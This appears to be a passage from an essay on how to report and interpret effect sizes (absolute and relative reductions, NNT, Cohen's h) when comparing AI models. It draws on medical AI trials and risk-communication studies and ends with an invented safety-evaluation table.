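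A user's input can also change the model's answer. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave models 61 difficult published cases, with or without a clinician's reasoning. Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, although some of this gain came from models repeating the correct diagnosis from the expert's list. Misleading reasoning lowered the share by 5.4 points.

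The average hides large differences between models. Misleading reasoning lowered GPT-4o's score by 29.8 points but did not lower the score of one version of Gemini 3 Pro. Human involvement therefore does not always shrink the gap between models. A benchmark that gives models only the case would understate Gemini's advantage for a clinician whose reasoning is wrong.

Whether a user notices a model's answer can depend on the software that displays it. One infant in the Penda study died after a visit during which AI Consult had produced several red warnings, including a recommendation to give oxygen. The visit was early in the study, when the warnings did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

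People have difficulty picking out the right advice when they cannot judge it themselves. In Bean and colleagues' study, the models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists were 39% correct, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance.

Trained clinicians do not always act on good advice either. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

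Sometimes every step succeeds. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri credits the tool with helping to catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. If Njeri had missed the defect, the mistake might not have been discovered within the trial's 14 days.

A rough calculation shows how quickly these steps reduce an effect. Suppose one model gives the right advice ten percentage points more often than another, people consult it in half of relevant cases, they act on 40% of the advice, and 5% of the mistakes they would otherwise make cause lasting harm. If these rates are independent,

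ARR for harm = 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.001

The NNT rises from 10 answers to 1,000 cases, even before accounting for how rarely the situation arises or for people who would have got it right anyway. The rates are unlikely to be independent, since people may ignore advice most often when it contradicts them, which is when it could help most.

Penda's figures show a similar drop in effect size from treatment errors to patient outcomes. The first study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits, but only about five fewer patients per 1,000 who still felt unwell. If both estimates were exact and nothing else had changed, avoiding an error would have made a difference that the patient noticed within eight days in about one in 14 cases. The true share could be zero.

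### Benchmarks as early evidence

The strongest argument for benchmark effect sizes is that studies of people are slow. The Kenyan trial began enrolling patients in April 2025, and its results appeared 14 months later. By then, OpenAI had released several newer models. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe one model at one time. A developer can rerun a benchmark on each new version within days and compare two models on identical cases.

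Benchmarks can also include situations too rare or too dangerous for a trial. Post hoc simulations for the Kenyan trial suggested that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A benchmark can consist entirely of emergencies without putting anyone at risk.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest combining benchmarks with human experiments. Researchers would measure uplift for some models in experiments with people, then fit a regression that predicts uplift from benchmark scores. They could use the regression to estimate uplift for new models, and repeat the human experiments as spot checks or when the estimate crosses a danger threshold.

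This plan is sensible, but little of the data it needs exists. Each experiment with people adds only one or a few models to the regression, and Vaccaro and colleagues find that existing uplift studies have too few participants, lack control groups and use inconsistent methods. Bean and colleagues' results also suggest that for some tasks there may be little correlation for the regression to use. A regression fitted to one interface could fail on the next. AI Consult's effect, for example, changed after its first month.

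Benchmarks can also leave out qualities, such as speed, that determine whether people use a model. Penda recognised that slower reasoning models can do better on difficult health questions, but it preferred GPT-4o partly because clinicians needed advice before they moved on to the next step.

For now, benchmark effect sizes are most useful for deciding what to test with people. A large gap on realistic cases is a good reason to run a trial, and a serious new failure is a good reason to delay one. Developers who want to claim that users make fewer errors, or that fewer people are harmed, need to measure those outcomes.

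## How readers understand the different measures

A developer or regulator who reads a comparison of two models usually sees only one or two of the possible measures. Medical researchers have run many experiments on how the choice of measure affects readers. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a summary of a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, explains the formats with an osteoporosis drug that lowers the risk of breaking a hip within three years from 10% to 5%. Researchers could say that the drug halves the risk (a relative reduction), lowers it by five percentage points (the ARR) or prevents one fracture for every 20 patients treated (the NNT). Evaluators could describe the models with 90% and 95% accuracy in the same three ways.

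### How much more relative reductions persuade

The review covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons between formats. It reports standardised mean differences, which divide the gap between two groups' average responses by the standard deviation of the responses. In the table, a positive value means the first format scored higher.

| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
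|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reduction against ARR | 0.02 (−0.39 to 0.43) | 0.41 (0.03 to 0.79) | 0.66 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Relative reduction against NNT | 0.73 (0.43 to 1.04) | 1.15 (0.80 to 1.50) | 0.65 (0.51 to 0.80) |
| ARR against NNT | 0.42 (0.12 to 0.71) | 0.79 (0.43 to 1.15) | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.15) |

If responses follow a normal distribution, a difference of 0.66 means that the average person who saw the relative reduction was more persuaded than about 75% of those who saw the ARR. Health professionals and the public responded similarly overall.

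Covey (2007), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of presenting treatment benefits in different formats*, combined 31 experiments and also found that people rated treatments more favourably when they saw relative reductions. The size of the effect varied a lot between experiments, and the exact wording of the relative and absolute reductions explained much of the variation. Two reports that both give an ARR could therefore still leave readers with different impressions. The effect was smaller among physicians, but other features of the studies largely accounted for that.

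Newer evidence on patients and the public is similar. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies. In 14 of 17 findings, people were more willing to act when shown a relative reduction than when shown the two risks or the difference between them. The other three showed no significant effect. In six of seven findings, the NNT made people less willing to act than most other formats did. Benda and colleagues count one of the larger experiments, *Communicating effectiveness of intervention for chronic diseases* (Stovring, Gyrd-Hansen and colleagues, 2008), as evidence for both patterns. It asked 1,169 Danes aged 40 to 59 whether they would accept a heart treatment after seeing one of four formats.

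Charts have a similar effect. People thought a difference was larger when a graphic showed only the people affected, such as 10 next to 5, than when it also showed the 90 and 95 unaffected. A bar chart of failure rates would probably exaggerate a gap between models in the same way if its axis stopped at 10%.

The closest parallel to the choice between failure rates and accuracies is a study of general practitioners, *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking*. In one group, 68% of the doctors (90 of 132) said they would take medication to halve their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease within ten years. In another group, only 18% (25 of 136) said they would take it to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. In a second example, with a higher-risk patient, the figures were 86% and 16%.

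A safety team could describe a model whose accuracy rises from 98% to 99% in either of these ways. However, the doctors who heard about a halved risk did not learn how low the risk already was, so the study does not isolate the effect of wording. Some might have declined if they had known the risk would fall from 2% to 1%.

A more persuasive format could lead people to accept something they would want if they fully understood it, so persuading more people is not necessarily a fault. Cochrane considers it uncertain whether presenting results as relative reductions helps people make decisions that fit their own values.

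### What readers get wrong

In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, Nadanovsky, de Oliveira and colleagues (2024) gave 101 Brazilian dentists an invented scenario about gum disease. Without treatment, 4 in 100 patients would lose several teeth. Treatment would reduce this to 3, and treatment plus antibiotics would reduce it to 2. Half the dentists saw these numbers, and the other half saw the 4% baseline risk with relative reductions of 25% and 50%. All the dentists then estimated how many patients in 100 each treatment would save from losing several teeth. The correct answers are 1 and 2.

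Of the dentists who saw absolute numbers, 31% got both answers right, compared with 24% of those who saw relative reductions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The most common answers in the relative group were 25 and 50, as if the percentages applied to all patients. In the absolute group, many dentists answered 97 and 98 because they credited the treatment with every patient who kept their teeth, though most of those patients would have kept them without it.

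Someone who reads that a model handled 92% of harmful requests safely could make the same mistake. In the invented example of 1,000 items, the better model passed 920, but the baseline also passed 870 of those.

Unlike in most earlier research, the dentists who saw absolute numbers rated the treatments as more effective, by 1.6 points out of 10 for treatment without antibiotics and 0.7 points for treatment with them. Nadanovsky and colleagues are unsure whether differences of that size are meaningful. The confusion over 97 and 98 patients may have contributed to them.

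Reviews disagree about whether absolute or relative reductions are easier to understand. The Cochrane review found little or no difference, but *Evidence based risk communication*, a review of 91 studies, found that readers were more accurate with absolute reductions. Some of the disagreement may arise because studies gave readers different tasks. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which people were better at picking the more effective treatment when they saw relative reductions. In two other studies it describes, people calculated the absolute difference more accurately from a pair of percentages than from a relative reduction. A relative reduction is enough to rank two treatments for the same patients, but not to work out how many patients benefit.

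Both the Cochrane review and *Evidence based risk communication* found that people understood the NNT less well than other formats. In a study that Benda and colleagues reviewed, people gave fewer correct answers with an NNT even when it accompanied other measures. The NNT made effects look smaller in the Cochrane review, but *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design decision aids for patients, warns that it may make them look larger. Perhaps some readers take a higher NNT to mean a greater benefit, when it means a smaller one.

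Studies also disagree on whether people understand percentages or counts better. In four of the five findings that Benda and colleagues compared, people calculated more accurately with rates such as "25 in 100" than with percentages or rates such as "1 in 4". But a large study found that people answered questions about a table of drug effects better with percentages alone than with rates or with both together. Large denominators seem especially hard to understand, and describing rare failures of AI models often requires denominators in the thousands. In *Exploring health literacy and preferences for risk communication among medical oncology patients*, 61% to 65% of patients understood risks such as 1 in 5, but only 36% indicated that they understood risks with large denominators.

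Adding a standardised effect size does not reliably help readers judge clinical relevance. Eisenhut, Wiemann and colleagues (2026), in *Not a panacea*, showed 121 medical students three invented abstracts and varied how much statistical information each contained. The fullest version included Cohen's d, the counterpart of h for averages. For a study with 15,000 patients and a d of only 0.12, the share of students who inferred clinical relevance from statistical significance fell from 88% with the least information to 61% with the most. Students' judgements did not improve in this way for the two smaller studies.

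The students also rated the size of each effect from 1 to 5. Averaged over all versions, they rated the large study's d of 0.12 at 3.25 and a d of 1.00 from a 20-person study at 3.14. They may have been judging clinical importance instead of standardised size. The researchers had accidentally swapped the two groups' averages in two versions of the large study's abstract, which made the drug appear to raise cholesterol, and none of the students commented on it.

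All these experiments used medical scenarios, so they apply to readers of AI evaluations only by analogy. Engineers may be more used to comparing error rates than patients are, but health professionals and the public responded similarly, which suggests that expertise gives limited protection. None of the studies in the Cochrane review involved policy makers, who are an important audience for safety evaluations, and none of its comparisons measured what people actually did. The two reviews by Benda and colleagues found no studies of how showing uncertainty affects how people interpret a difference. An AI lab could gather some of the missing evidence with little effort by showing its staff results for the same two models in different formats and asking which model they would deploy.

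### What reporting rules ask for

Partly because of results like these, the guidance for medical trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, asks for both an absolute and a relative effect. It adds that an NNT can be helpful and that authors should never report results only as p-values.

Its model table comes from a trial that compared early treatment with delayed, selective treatment. The outcome was death or dependence on oxygen on the baby's due date.

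| Early treatment | Delayed treatment | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Risk difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 429 of 1,344 (31.9%) | 514 of 1,346 (38.2%) | 0.84 (0.75 to 0.93) | −6.3 points (−9.9 to −2.7) |

A reader can check every figure from the counts, and can calculate an NNT of about 16 if they want one.

*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* also warns against the common error of giving a separate confidence interval for each group's result instead of one for the difference between them. AI papers such as ObjexMT make this error too.

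Many researchers do not follow the guidance. Hall, Watson and colleagues (2026) write in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* that past reviews found only 8% to 20% of trials reported both relative and absolute effects. Trials omit the absolute effect more often than the relative one. AI safety papers tend to omit the relative effect instead, since they most often report the difference in accuracy.

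Advice for AI evaluators puts more weight on uncertainty than on the choice of effect size. McKinney and colleagues recommend confidence intervals and a sample size large enough to detect a meaningful difference, though they acknowledge that researchers are still working out acceptable thresholds for many metrics. Their table of statistical techniques includes McNemar's test but not risk difference, relative risk or NNT. They also direct authors to TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting checklist for medical studies of language models that emphasises transparency and performance on specific tasks. *SafeLLM4SE* does call for an effect size, and an evaluator who also follows the medical rule would add the failure ratio.

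### A model report

The example below adds a second test, on 1,000 harmless requests, to the invented comparison of two models on 1,000 harmful ones. Model A is the baseline.

| Failure | Model A | Model B | ARR in points (95% interval) | Failure ratio (95% interval) | Failures B fixed | Failures B introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with a harmful request | 100 of 1,000 (10.0%) | 80 of 1,000 (8.0%) | 2.0 (0.25 to 3.75) | 0.80 (0.66 to 0.97) | 50 | 30 |
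| Refusing a harmless request | 20 of 1,000 (2.0%) | 35 of 1,000 (3.5%) | −1.5 (−2.5 to −0.5) | 1.75 (1.21 to 2.53) | 5 | 20 |

*We drew each set of requests at random from a pool of 20,000 that specialists had written in English; each model answered every request once at its default settings, and two people who did not know which model had written an answer graded it.*

An evaluator who used an LLM judge would name the judge in that sentence and give its sensitivity and specificity for each model. If any answers were missing, the evaluator would report how many and how they were counted.

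The table gives failures instead of successes partly because the ratio requires failure rates and partly because of a finding, from only one study that Benda and colleagues reviewed, that people picked the better treatment more reliably from death rates than from survival rates. Printing counts beside percentages may make the table slightly harder to read, but it lets readers check the calculations, and the last two columns let them recalculate the paired intervals.

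The two rows also show why readers need absolute differences as well as ratios. Model B gives 20 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests and makes 15 more needless refusals per 1,000 harmless ones. The ratios alone make this look like a poor exchange, with 20% fewer harmful answers but 75% more needless refusals. Cochrane argues against reporting relative values alone because they do not allow a fair comparison of benefits and harms.

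The table omits the NNT because readers can calculate it from the ARR, many people misunderstand it, and its interval is awkward whenever the ARR might be zero. For the harmful requests, the NNT would be 50, with an interval from 27 to about 400. It may still be useful to readers who already know it, and *Patient-reported outcomes in meta-analyses* suggests it for them. Eisenhut and colleagues think reporting it more consistently in medical abstracts may help doctors judge clinical relevance, although they did not test this. The Incidental Economist's *Do NNTs work?* defends it as a way to show how few patients some treatments help, but concedes that this does not make it easy to understand. An evaluator writing for doctors could reasonably add "one fewer harmful answer per 50 harmful requests" below the table.

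Cohen's h is harder to justify in a summary for decision makers. It is 0.07 for the harmful requests and 0.09 for the harmless ones. This makes the increase in refusals look like the larger change, although fewer answers per 1,000 changed. Both values are far below the threshold for "small", despite the 30 new harmful answers. Cohen's h does help researchers plan the size of a test, so it fits better in the methods section, next to the sample size calculation.
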